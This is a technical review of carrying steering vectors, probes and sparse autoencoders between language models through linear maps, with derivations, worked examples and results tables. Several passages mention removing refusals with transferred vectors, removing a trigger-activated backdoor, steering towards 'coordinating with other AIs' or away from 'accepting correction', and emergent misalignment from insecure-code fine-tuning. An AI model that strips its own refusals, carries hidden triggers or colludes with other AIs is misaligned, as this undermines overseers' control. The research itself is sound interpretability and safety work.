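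The rotation with rescaled axes accounts for most of ridge regression's advantage. Murphy and Brostow first rescale each model's space so that its vectors vary about equally in every direction, then fit the rotation between the rescaled spaces and restore the target's original scales. The rescaling uses each model's own statistics, so only the rotation depends on how words are paired across models. The models therefore seem to arrange words in similar ways but give some directions more weight than others.

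Part of the agreement is already present in the output layers. A ridge map fitted between the models' output vectors reached a correlation of 0.68, not far below the rotation's 0.72 in late layers. The lens has a much clearer advantage in early layers, at 20% to 33% of the depth, where ridge maps between lens vectors reached about 0.85 and those between output vectors reached only 0.44 to 0.48.

The same pattern holds for ordinary activations, which matters more for fitting the maps described above. When each word's average activation was used instead of its lens vector, the rotation reached 0.81 and ridge regression reached 0.89.

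A rotation can also come close to the best linear map when neither works well. Rotations between language models and image classifiers never trained on text achieved about 85% of the effect of ridge regression, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the target's own vectors.

### Why training leads to a linear map

The success of linear maps is not entirely a surprise. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that two models with identical predictions must have linearly related final activations, under mild conditions. The proof rests on the form of the output layer. A language model gives token *t* a probability proportional to exp(*f* · *g*ₜ), where *f* is the final activation after normalisation and *g*ₜ is the token's output vector. The argument has three steps:

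1. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens, *s* and *t*. The normalising constant cancels, leaving *f* · (*g*ₛ − *g*ₜ).
2. If two models always give the same probabilities, this number is the same in both, for every text and every pair of tokens.
3. With as many independent pairs of tokens as the activation has dimensions, these equalities form a system of linear equations. Solving it gives one model's final activation as a fixed invertible matrix times the other's.

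Suppose activations are one-dimensional, and the output vectors of "yes" and "no" differ by 2 in model A and by 1 in model B. If both models always give the same odds of "yes" against "no", B's activation must be twice A's on every text. The condition on token pairs is easy to meet because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

The theorem does not determine which invertible matrix connects the models. Any invertible matrix leaves the predictions unchanged if the output vectors change to compensate. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it is the same whether the matrix is a rotation or a stretch.

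The guarantee also doesn't cover every way researchers use linear maps. It applies to the final activation, not the middle of the residual stream, and the original proof requires the two models to have equal widths. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to models of different widths, but the linear relation then holds only between the parts of the activations that affect the predictions, and these parts can have no more dimensions than the narrower model.

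A more serious limitation is that real models never make identical predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, without their representations being close to linearly related. In their construction, on every input, both models become almost certain of the same answer. The probabilities of the wrong answers then hardly affect the divergence, so one model can place "cat" next to "dog" while the other places it next to "truck".

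Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well. Language models may be less prone to this problem, because many tokens have several plausible continuations and the model has to get their relative probabilities right. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may also be less prone to it.

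Some training setups do lead to a rotation. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that a classifier trained with cross-entropy recovers the hidden variables that generated its data, up to a linear map, assuming those variables form clusters on a sphere. If the output vectors must all have length 1, the map is a rotation with a uniform change of scale, so two classifiers trained this way would differ only by such a map. Language models normally have output vectors of different lengths, so the rotation result does not apply to them.

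### Why normalisation is not enough

With RMSNorm, the common form of normalisation, later weights can compensate for little more than a rotation of the activations. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) still point in the same directions, so RMSNorm gives the same results for them as before, and any linear correction in the later weights must leave both unchanged. Such a correction leaves every vector unchanged, so it can't fix (1, 1), which has become (2, 1) and points in a new direction. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve all lengths.

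The angles between a model's directions are therefore a real property of that model rather than an arbitrary result of its coordinates, but they can differ between models. The directions for French and formality might be 90 degrees apart in model A and 60 degrees apart in model B. Normalisation prevents either angle from changing without a change in the model's behaviour, but it does not make the two angles equal. Because rotations preserve angles, no rotation can map model A's pair of directions onto model B's.

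Cross-entropy training can link two models by a linear map, but that map may stretch the activations. Normalisation fixes the angles within each model but does not relate them to the other model's angles. Neither is enough alone to make the models differ by a rotation, but together they would be enough in one ideal case. If two models of equal width used RMSNorm and made identical predictions on a rich enough set of texts, a linear map would connect their final activations, which would all have the same length. A linear map that preserves the length of enough different vectors must be a rotation. Real models make different predictions, and the argument does not cover the middle layers, where researchers usually look for feature directions.

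Murphy and Brostow show that two models' lens vectors differ by a rotation, up to a uniform scale, exactly when the inner products between words are proportional in the two models. To first order, those inner products determine the side effects of steering, so a rotation would relate the models' lens vectors only if the models responded to steering in the same way. But when each model was steered with its own lens vectors, the side effects in models from different families had a correlation of only about 0.45.

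That is well below the 0.72 to 0.78 between a rotated vector and the target model's own vector, both tested in the target model. A rotated vector therefore has side effects much like those of the target's own vector, even though the same word's vector has rather different side effects in the source model.

Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic representation hypothesis supplies the missing step. If models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn about the same world, their inner products will be similar and a rotation will approximately map one model's representations onto the other's. Murphy and Brostow have not tested this explanation directly. When they replaced the usual normalisation in small image classifiers, rotations worked no worse relative to ridge regression. But the replacement also allows only coordinate changes that preserve angles, so the experiment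 can't rule out that such restrictions contribute.

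## Carrying steering vectors, probes and autoencoders through a map

An affine map converts activations, but researchers mostly want to convert directions, and the right conversion depends on how a direction is used. Steering vectors change activations and probes read them, so the same direction must be converted differently for each use unless the two models differ only by a rotation. An SAE contains both kinds of direction, so transferring it requires both conversions.

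### The rule for steering vectors

As before, let the map predict the target activation as *Wx* + *b*. If we add a steering vector *v* to the source activation, the prediction changes by

*W*(*x* + *v*) + *b* − (*Wx* + *b*) = *Wv*.

The offset cancels, so the carried steering vector is *Wv*. Researchers normally rescale it afterwards to suit the target model.

To carry a mean difference, Armstrong and colleagues convert the source activations of all the examples and then subtract one class's average from the other's. Because the map is affine, the average of the converted activations equals the converted average, so the result is again *Wv*.

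### The rule for probes

A probe *p* gives the source activation *x* the score *p* · *x*. In the target model we have only the target activation *y*, so we need a reverse map that estimates *x* as *My* + *c*. Putting this estimate into the score gives

*p* · (*My* + *c*) = (*M*ᵀ*p*) · *y* + *p* · *c*.

The carried probe is therefore *M*ᵀ*p*, where *M*ᵀ is the reverse matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change how the texts rank, but it can change which ones pass a fixed threshold.

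Suppose the target model stores the first source coordinate at twice the size and the second at half the size. The forward matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, the reverse matrix has 0.5 and 2, and there are no offsets. The vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 0.5) if it is a steering vector and (0.5, 2) if it is a probe.

We can check both results on the source activation (3, 1), which converts to (6, 0.5). The source probe gives 3 + 1 = 4, and the carried probe gives 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Steering in the source model gives (4, 2), which converts to (8, 1). Adding the carried steering vector (2, 0.5) to (6, 0.5) also gives (8, 1).

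Swapping the rules breaks both probing and steering. The source activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4, but if we read with (2, 0.5) in the target model, they score 12.25 and 4.75. If we steer with (0.5, 2), the target activation moves to (6.5, 2.5), which is (3.25, 5) in source coordinates, so nearly all of the push has gone into the second coordinate. To have the same effect in a coordinate where the target's activations are larger, a steering vector needs a larger entry and a probe needs a smaller weight.

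The two rules agree if the map is a rotation *R*. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, *R*ᵀ, and transposing that gives *R* again, so steering vectors and probes are both multiplied by *R*. If the map also scales all directions equally, the two results differ in length but not in direction. They point in different directions only when the map stretches some directions more than others.

Fitted maps preserve the score only approximately, because the reverse map is not an exact inverse. Chen and colleagues, who gave both rules in 2025, trained their two maps to undo each other, while Sadeghi and Becker fitted theirs separately.

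### Measuring recovery

Recovery compares the carried direction with the native one, after subtracting what happens without either:

recovery = (*E*carried − *E*none) / (*E*native − *E*none),

where *E* is the measured effect. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts without steering, 60% with its native refusal direction and 40% with a carried one. Recovery is then (40 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.6.

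A common measure for probes is the AUROC, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which takes the place of *E*none. If the native probe scores 0.96 and the carried one 0.90, recovery is 0.40 / 0.46 = 0.87.

The ratio becomes unstable when the native direction has little effect. If the native direction raised refusals from 10% to 12% and the carried one raised them to 14%, recovery would be 2, although neither had much effect. Armstrong and colleagues therefore average recovery only over target models whose own direction works. Even when recovery is high, a control direction is needed to show that the effect is specific to the concept.

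### Probes and steering vectors across three model families

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker compared how well the two kinds of direction transfer between models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which form six ordered pairs, and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The labelled examples were true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a question-answering test, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, without any of the concept examples.

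For steering they carried the mean difference. For probing they carried a version adjusted for how much activations vary within each class:

*p* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the classes and λ controls how strong the adjustment is. Suppose Δ is (1, 1), but activations of the same class have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. With λ = 1, the probe is (0.1, 0.5), so it relies mainly on the less noisy coordinate.

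The adjustment made a large difference. In all three models, the best probes were closer to the adjusted end of this family, while the best steering vectors were closer to the plain mean difference. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 as a probe, yet adding it still changed the model's behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker measured steering towards truthfulness by the difference in log-probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". They compared carried and native vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so a carried vector could not do well just by changing the model's predictions more.

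| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

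The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' performance above chance, and the carried mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the native steering effect. Probes did better in 11 of the 12 cases.

By the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set beforehand, this is weaker evidence than it looks. They counted a recovery of at least 0.8 as strong and one below 0.5 as weak. Only the transfer from Llama to Gemma on truthfulness had strong probe recovery but weak steering recovery. Two sentiment transfers, Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen, were strong on both. The other nine cases were inconclusive because steering worked only partly, with recovery between 0.5 and 0.8.

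Part of the gap between probes and steering arises because AUROC can't exceed 1. When the native probe already scores 0.96 to 0.98, a carried probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of the AUROC above chance. The carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native probes' separation, and by that measure they beat the steering vectors in nine cases instead of 11.

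The maps may also account for some of the lost steering effect. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance on unseen neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the concept texts, so a carried vector that steers weakly doesn't show that the target model lacks a matching direction. The 12 cases also aren't independent, since each of the three models takes part in eight of them.

A carried vector can reproduce most of the native vector's effect without resembling it. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they kept 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker think most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the carried vectors match the smaller part that is related to it.

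For a third concept, not knowing the answer, they also tested random control directions. They steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions and measured how many uncertain errors, wrong answers that change when the model answers again, became abstentions. Qwen's native vector converted 30% of these errors and the vector carried from Llama converted 12%, a recovery of 0.40. But a random direction with the same side effect converted 9%. Recovery falls to about 0.14 if we use the random direction as the zero point. The vector carried from Gemma to Qwen did much better, converting 24% of the errors.

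Sadeghi and Becker also tried swapping the two rules. Probes carried into Gemma with the steering rule had a recovery between −0.10 and 0.17, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 with the probe rule. Gemma's mean differences hardly steered the other models when carried over with the probe rule. Using the wrong rule did less damage between Llama and Qwen. The steering rule produces something like the target's own mean difference, which is a reasonable probe in Llama and Qwen but a poor one in Gemma.

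An orthogonal Procrustes map, for which the rules coincide, carried probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma.

### Moving a whole sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns an activation *x* into feature strengths *f* = σ(*Ex* + *e*) and rebuilds the activation as *Df* + *d*. Here *E* is the encoder, *D* is the decoder, *e* and *d* are offsets, and σ is the step that sets weak features to zero. Chen and colleagues apply a source model's SAE to a target activation *y* in three steps:

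1. They convert *y* to the source model's coordinates, which gives *My* + *c*.
2. They compute the feature strengths, σ(*E*(*My* + *c*) + *e*), and the source model's reconstruction, *Df* + *d*.
3. They convert the reconstruction back, which gives *W*(*Df* + *d*) + *b*.

Multiplying out the brackets gives

*f* = σ((*EM*)*y* + (*Ec* + *e*)) and *ŷ* = (*WD*)*f* + (*Wd* + *b*).

This has the form of an ordinary SAE for the target model, with encoder *EM*, decoder *WD*, and the two remaining brackets as offsets. The encoder's rows follow the probe rule because they read features, and the decoder's columns follow the steering rule because they write them. The SAE needs the constant *Ec* because it helps determine whether a feature is active, whereas ranking texts with a probe requires no such constant.

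The derivation is exact, but the SAE it produces is mediocre. Chen and colleagues moved SAEs from the smaller to the larger model in each of their three pairs, with no further training. The table shows the share of variance each transferred SAE leaves unexplained, and how much next-token loss rises when its reconstruction replaces the real activation. For comparison, it also shows the loss added by the round trip through the two maps without an SAE.

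| Pair | Unexplained variance: original SAE | Unexplained variance: carried SAE | Added loss: original SAE | Added loss: round trip only | Added loss: carried SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m → 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

In the Gemma pair, the original SAE leaves 21% of the smaller model's variance unexplained, and the carried SAE leaves 42% of the larger model's variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difference to width, since a carried SAE can use no more dimensions than the smaller model has.

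Width can't be the main reason in GPT-2, however. The round trip has the same width limit and adds only 0.04 to the loss. The SAE adds only 0.08 in its own model, but together they add 0.96. A likely explanation is that the round trip preserves some information in directions that the smaller model rarely uses, and the SAE has no features for those directions. This problem seems much smaller in the Gemma pair, where the carried SAE adds about as much loss as the round trip alone plus the SAE in its own model.

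### A carried SAE as a starting point

Chen and colleagues found that the carried SAE was more useful as a starting point for training a new one. On Pythia-160m, training from the carried SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random weights. This figure includes the computation used to fit the maps but assumes the activations are already stored. The features also rotated less during training, so many had started near their final directions.

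The method saves computation only if the smaller model's SAE already exists. By the study's estimates, a full training run for the Pythia-70m SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as one for Pythia-160m, so someone who trained the small SAE only as a starting point would use more computation than they saved. The method suits developers who want SAEs for every size of model in a family. For very small dictionaries, the maps alone take more computation than they save.

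The advantage also shrinks as training continues. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of error against computation, and in both the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs the error fell more slowly when training started from the carried SAE. The new SAE also inherited dead features from the old one. They left out the loss term that revives dead features, and adding it might fix this.

A carried SAE can also supply features for probes. On eight classification tasks, Chen and colleagues picked up to 50 features that best separated the classes in Pythia-70m and used the same features in Pythia-160m. When they reused the old classifier unchanged, it beat randomly chosen features on most tasks but did badly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the classifier on the same features almost closed the gap to a native SAE, so the features still contained the necessary information but the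 old weights no longer suited them. Ordinary probes trained on Pythia-70m's activations came close to native accuracy without retraining.

### Steering the language of a reply

Chen and colleagues carried their response-language vectors for 20 languages between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and tested them on 163 prompts that did not ask for a particular language. To steer, they set each activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in the desired language. They recalculated that average in the target model, so the test also required running some text in the desired language through that model.

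The results varied widely by language. The German vector from the 2B model made the 9B model answer in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the native vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. From 9B to 2B, the transferred vector scored 79% for German, compared with 81% for the native vector, and 0% for Latvian, compared with 50%.

Averages over all the languages are misleading here. From 2B to 9B, the carried vectors succeeded 22% of the time and the native ones 32%, an apparent recovery of about 0.7. But the native vectors almost always failed in ten languages that are consecutive when sorted by language code, from Finnish to Romanian. In French, for example, the native vector worked only 9% of the time, while the carried one worked 69% of the time. Because these failures follow the order of the codes, they look more like a fault in part of the experiment than a property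 of the model. In the other ten languages, the carried vectors succeeded 20% of the time and the native ones 58%, so recovery was only about 0.35.

Vectors for languages that were more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English corpus used to fit the map, tended to carry better. The map is therefore a likely cause of the failures, since the native Greek vector shows that the 9B model has a usable direction for Greek.

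### Features that carry well or badly

To compare individual features, Chen and colleagues estimated how much each one contributes to the model's predictions. At each token, they multiplied the feature's strength by the amount its decoder direction raises the score of the actual next token. They then correlated each original feature's contributions with those of its carried version.

They also sorted the features into structural and semantic ones. A language model rewrote each sentence five times, keeping its grammar and punctuation but replacing its content words. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that were active in all versions of a sentence as structural (such as a feature for the last comma in a list) and the others as semantic (such as a feature for food).

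Structural features all transferred fairly well, while semantic features split into a group that transferred very well and a group that transferred badly. One reason is that structural features are active more often, so errors on them add more to the squared error that the map minimises. Chen and colleagues also suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's SAE would lack. Their correlations fit either explanation. The division into structural and semantic features is also rough, since a feature for the word "But" counts as structural if the rewriting keeps that word.

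A few features in GPT-2 small have known functions, which allows a closer check of the transfer. Two of them are entropy features. They write mostly to directions that the output layer is barely sensitive to, so they affect how confident a prediction is more than which word it favours. Both kept these properties when mapped to GPT-2 medium.

Another feature switches off an attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. After the transfer, this feature still switched off a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also switched on a different one. A transferred feature can therefore keep a known function in the target model and gain another, depending on which later components use it. Three features are too few to show how common this is.

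### Reusing one labelled dictionary for many models

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, keep one labelled SAE as a reference and map other models to its feature strengths, rather than moving the SAE's weights to give each model its own dictionary. Their reference is an SAE with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. To steer Llama towards "dogs and cats", for example, they select four features with suitable labels, give each a weight of 1 and convert this list into a direction in Llama's activations. They fitted the maps on 500,000 sentences, using the highest value of each coordinate or feature in a sentence to avoid having to match tokens.

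They also compared carried vectors with native ones at five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, building both from the same labelled sentences on ten concepts. The score measures how much steering, at the best strength tested, closes the gap between the unsteered share of texts that express the concept and 100%. Native vectors averaged 37.8 and vectors carried by a Procrustes map averaged 32.2, a recovery of about 0.85. Random directions averaged 2.5. At the earliest layer, the carried vectors scored higher than the native ones (19.6 versus 16.9).

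This is a good result across two families, but the scoring was lenient. The judge was a language model, and its instructions included an example of success for the concept "Paris" in which the text names Paris, Texas and then lists one year after another. A vector could therefore score well even if it made the text incoherent.

Puri and colleagues conclude that Procrustes is the best of their five mapping methods. Linear regression averaged only 4.6 in the same steering test, although Murphy and Brostow found that ridge regression slightly outperformed a rotation. Details of the procedure may explain much of the difference. Puri and colleagues used no ridge penalty in their regression, which matters when thousands of features are rarely active. They also rescaled every row of the matrix to unit length, which changes the direction that a regression produces but has no effect on a Procrustes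 matrix, whose rows already have unit length. In a separate test of reading, they used the forward matrix for every method. This is the rule for steering, and applying it to reading is harmless for Procrustes but wrong for regression.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) builds a shared space that belongs to no single model. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all the models share small nonlinear networks that do the rest of the conversion. Probes and a single SAE then operate on the shared activations. The researchers trained the space on four models, froze it, and fitted adapters for a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, without labels. Probes trained on the first four models averaged an AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo over nine concepts, close to their 0.966 on the original four. Without a probe trained on OLMo itself for comparison, we don't know how much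 of such a probe's performance the transfer recovers.

Kim and colleagues also chose the five models in a way that favoured good results. They first fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and kept only the candidates whose map could usually pick out the matching text among 4,096. The maps succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models kept and at most 5% of the time for those rejected.

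## Tests of steering vector transfer across model families

The steering vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred between model families kept only part of the native vectors' effect. Other researchers have tested more behaviours, and their conclusions range from transferred vectors working as well as native ones to transferred vectors having effects that a random vector could also produce. They disagree partly because they chose different control directions and steering strengths.

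### Affine and autoencoder maps

Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. One task was to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger, and another concerned refusal. Armstrong and colleagues note that Oozeer's team used both affine and autoencoder maps and trained them on each task's own data. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, add that the team relied mainly on the autoencoders and had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

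An autoencoder map is a small nonlinear network, so it can fit relations between models that an affine map cannot. But a steering vector then has no single counterpart in the target model, because its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to. If a map squares its input, for example, adding 1 to a source activation of 1 raises the output by 3 (from 1 to 4), but adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises it by 7 (from 9 to 16). Successful steering through an autoencoder map is therefore weaker evidence that the two models represent a concept along corresponding directions.

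Bello and colleagues had more success with affine maps, but on an easier pair of models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, which belong to the same family and share a tokenizer. They fitted their maps on ten million tokens of general text from the Pile, and added chat data for the chat models. In one published example, a vector for dogs from the 2B model made the 9B model continue an unrelated passage with a dog-catcher and a puppy's obedience training. A transferred vector also removed refusals about as well as one from the target model itself.

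For a broader test, they steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. On most tasks, its preferences under the transferred vector correlated highly with those under the native vector. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the preferences depend on the questions as well as on the steering. At a steering strength of zero, the two runs are identical and the correlation is exactly 1, so a vector too weak to affect the preferences would still give a correlation of almost 1.

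The published formula also adds the map's constant offset to each transferred vector, which appears to be the same error as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score. Testing the formula on a random source direction would have exposed both problems, but the main experiments do not include this control.

Bello and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of a linear relation in two published SAEs, one for each model. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 decoder directions to the 2B model's. The error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But if every decoder direction has a length of 1, as is usual, the map leaves 114²/16,384 = 79% of the 2B directions' total squared length unexplained. A map with 3,584 inputs would leave about 78% unexplained even if the two sets of directions were unrelated. The random matrices probably gave a larger error only because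 their entries were larger. Separately trained SAEs list their features in different orders, so the map had little chance of finding a relation even if one exists.

### Eleven concepts in Llama and Qwen

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred steering vectors among the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. They fitted the maps between models by least squares, using the same texts that defined the vector in most tests. For seven of their eleven concepts, they asked 50 two-choice questions and measured the probability of the answer that expresses the concept. The table shows some of the results. Cells with two values give one for each possible source model.

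| Concept and target model | No steering | Native vector | Carried vectors | Random matrix instead of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs, Llama 2 | 30% | 75% | 73%, 75% | 52%, 50% |
| Coordinating with other AIs, Qwen2 | 9% | 11% | 11%, 11% | 49%, 51% |
| Accepting correction, Llama 2 | 64% | 91% | 91%, 91% | 47%, 50% |
| Preferring immediate rewards, Llama 3.1 | 62% | 91% | 89%, 90% | 51%, 51% |

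The transferred steering vectors came close to the native ones. For example, the vector for coordinating with other AIs had a recovery of 0.95 when transferred from Qwen2 to Llama 2.

A higher score does not prove that a vector carries the concept, as the last column shows. When Huang and colleagues replaced the map with a matrix of random numbers, nearly all the probabilities moved towards 50%, as they would with guessing. In Qwen2, the resulting vector raised the probability of the answer about coordinating with other AIs from 9% to about 50%, while the native vector raised it only to 11%. The meaningless vector probably disrupted the model so much that it could no longer distinguish between the answers.

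The random matrix comparison shows that the map matters, but it isn't a fair control for the transferred vector. A random matrix changes a vector's length as well as its direction, and a vector that is too long can disrupt a model regardless of its direction. A random vector of the same length as the transferred one would have been a better control.

Huang and colleagues count only four cases in which a transferred vector failed to improve on the unsteered model, but in their main results the steered model did worse in ten of the 108 such comparisons across all measures. Six of those ten comparisons use ratings of longer answers for sycophancy and refusal. Huang and colleagues also report that transferred vectors beat native ones in 31 of 42 cases for the first seven concepts. Seven concepts, three target models and two measures make 42 cases, so each case seems to compare the native vector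 with the better of two transferred ones. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength by hand for the other four concepts. On a scale from 0 to 10, the happiness of Llama 2's replies rose from 5.6 to 8.5 with its native vector and to 9.2 and 8.9 with the transferred ones. The transferred vectors may have scored higher only because the steering was stronger. When the maps were fitted on texts about a different concept, the scores were only 6.3 and 5.7. Transferred vectors also removed refusals about as effectively as native ones.

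### Control directions

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour simply by pushing its activations far from their usual values. To find out whether this explains a result, researchers can replace the carried vector with a control direction of the same length. Armstrong and colleagues used three controls:

- **A random direction** shows what any push of that size does to the target model.
- **A direction orthogonal to the native one** is a random direction without the part that points along the native vector. If it works too, the effect does not depend on the native direction.
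- **A random source direction sent through the same map** shows what the map itself contributes. A fitted map tends to send its inputs towards directions in which the target's activations vary a lot, and the target may be especially sensitive to pushes along them.

The random and orthogonal controls are almost the same in a wide model, because a random direction is already nearly perpendicular to the native one. If only one of them changes behaviour, the difference may be due to chance, so researchers should test several directions of each kind.

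An invented example shows how a success rate can be misleading without these controls. Suppose three models insert computer code into ordinary replies, and we try to stop them with a vector from another model. The table gives the share of replies without code.

| Direction added | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Native | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Carried | 76% | 76% | 76% |
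| Random | 42% | 74% | 42% |
| Orthogonal to the native one | 41% | 73% | 41% |
| Random source direction, mapped | 43% | 75% | 75% |

In all three models, the transferred vector has a success rate of 76% and a recovery of 0.9, but model X is the only one where it does something the controls do not. Model Y stops inserting code after almost any perturbation. In model Z, ordinary random directions have no effect, but the map turns even a random source direction into an effective vector. With the mapped random direction as the zero point, recovery is still 0.89 in model X but only 0.2 in models Y and Z.

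*SteerCheck* (2026) proposes two stricter controls for steering within one model, which could also be used for vectors carried between models. The first takes random directions only from the eight dimensions in which the activations vary most. The second starts from the pairs of examples that define the steering vector, such as a polite and a rude reply to the same question, and reverses the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging. This keeps the data and the method but removes the consistent contrast between polite and rude. The result can still overlap somewhat with the real vector, so a small effect from this control isn't surprising.

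### A misalignment direction that failed its controls

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) ran control experiments on one model from each of four families: Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Ministral-3 (3 billion). Syed fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated prompts. Syed measured emergent misalignment by counting the replies that contained code or insecure programming practices on 115 prompts, most of them unrelated to programming. To get the misalignment direction, Syed subtracted the original model's average last-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's.

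Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by between 21 and 51 replies. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and orthogonal vectors of the same length changed the count by at most 2. Gemma's result was less certain because one random vector reproduced at least half of the effect, although three others did not.

Syed then used ridge maps to carry each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 carried directions had a clear effect. None of the directions carried into Gemma worked, and Llama's direction did not work in any other model. The table compares the six effective directions with the native ones. The last two columns show whether a control reproduced at least half of the carried direction's effect.

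| Source → target | Reduction, native | Reduction, carried | Recovery | Random control: at least half? | Orthogonal control: at least half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 38 | 43 | 1.13 | Yes | No |
| Qwen → Llama | 51 | 46 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen → Ministral | 38 | 25 | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma → Ministral | 38 | 20 | 0.53 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma → Llama | 51 | 23 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
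| Ministral → Llama | 51 | 13 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |

Gemma's direction achieves higher recovery in Qwen than Qwen's own direction does, but a random vector reproduced at least half of the effect in every case. Syed concludes that the transferred directions change behaviour in a way that isn't specific to misalignment. The paper reports only whether each control passed or failed, so the random vectors may have reproduced anywhere from about half of the effect to all of it.

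Steering strength may explain part of this failure. Random vectors with the length of Qwen's native direction had almost no effect on Qwen, but a random vector with the length of Gemma's carried direction had a large effect, probably because the carried direction was longer. Syed's method does not rescale carried directions to the native length, so weaker steering might have revealed an effect specific to the carried direction.

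Random vectors can also succeed easily at this task, because many kinds of disruption can stop a model from inserting code. Making a model insert code is harder, and even the native directions mostly failed to do it. Adding them to the original models raised the number of replies with code from 4 to 14 in Qwen and left it at 4 in the other three. The weakest result, a reduction of 13 in the fine-tuned Llama, is only slightly larger than the chance variation between runs, since that model gave between 72 and 83 replies with code without any steering.

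Transferred directions sometimes do better than such controls. In a much larger study, Armstrong and colleagues found that all three kinds of control had almost no effect on refusal, and that how well the transferred directions worked depended heavily on the text used to fit the map.

### A direction that passed the mapped control

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used a map to transfer a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger models of the same family. The direction shortens a model's written reasoning by discouraging it from repeatedly checking its work. On 400 maths questions, it reduced the number of tokens Qwen3-8B generated by 31.9%, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A random direction from the 1.7B model, transferred through the same map, made the output 6.6% longer, so general disruption can't explain the reduction.

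A steering vector made from the 8B model's own activations saved 26.7%, less than the carried vector's 31.9%. Dividing 31.9 by 26.7 would not give a meaningful recovery, because Vitenko computed the 8B model's vector as a mean difference but made the carried vector by editing written descriptions of the 1.7B model's activations. A mean difference carried from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, which gives a recovery of 0.82 (22.0 / 26.7).

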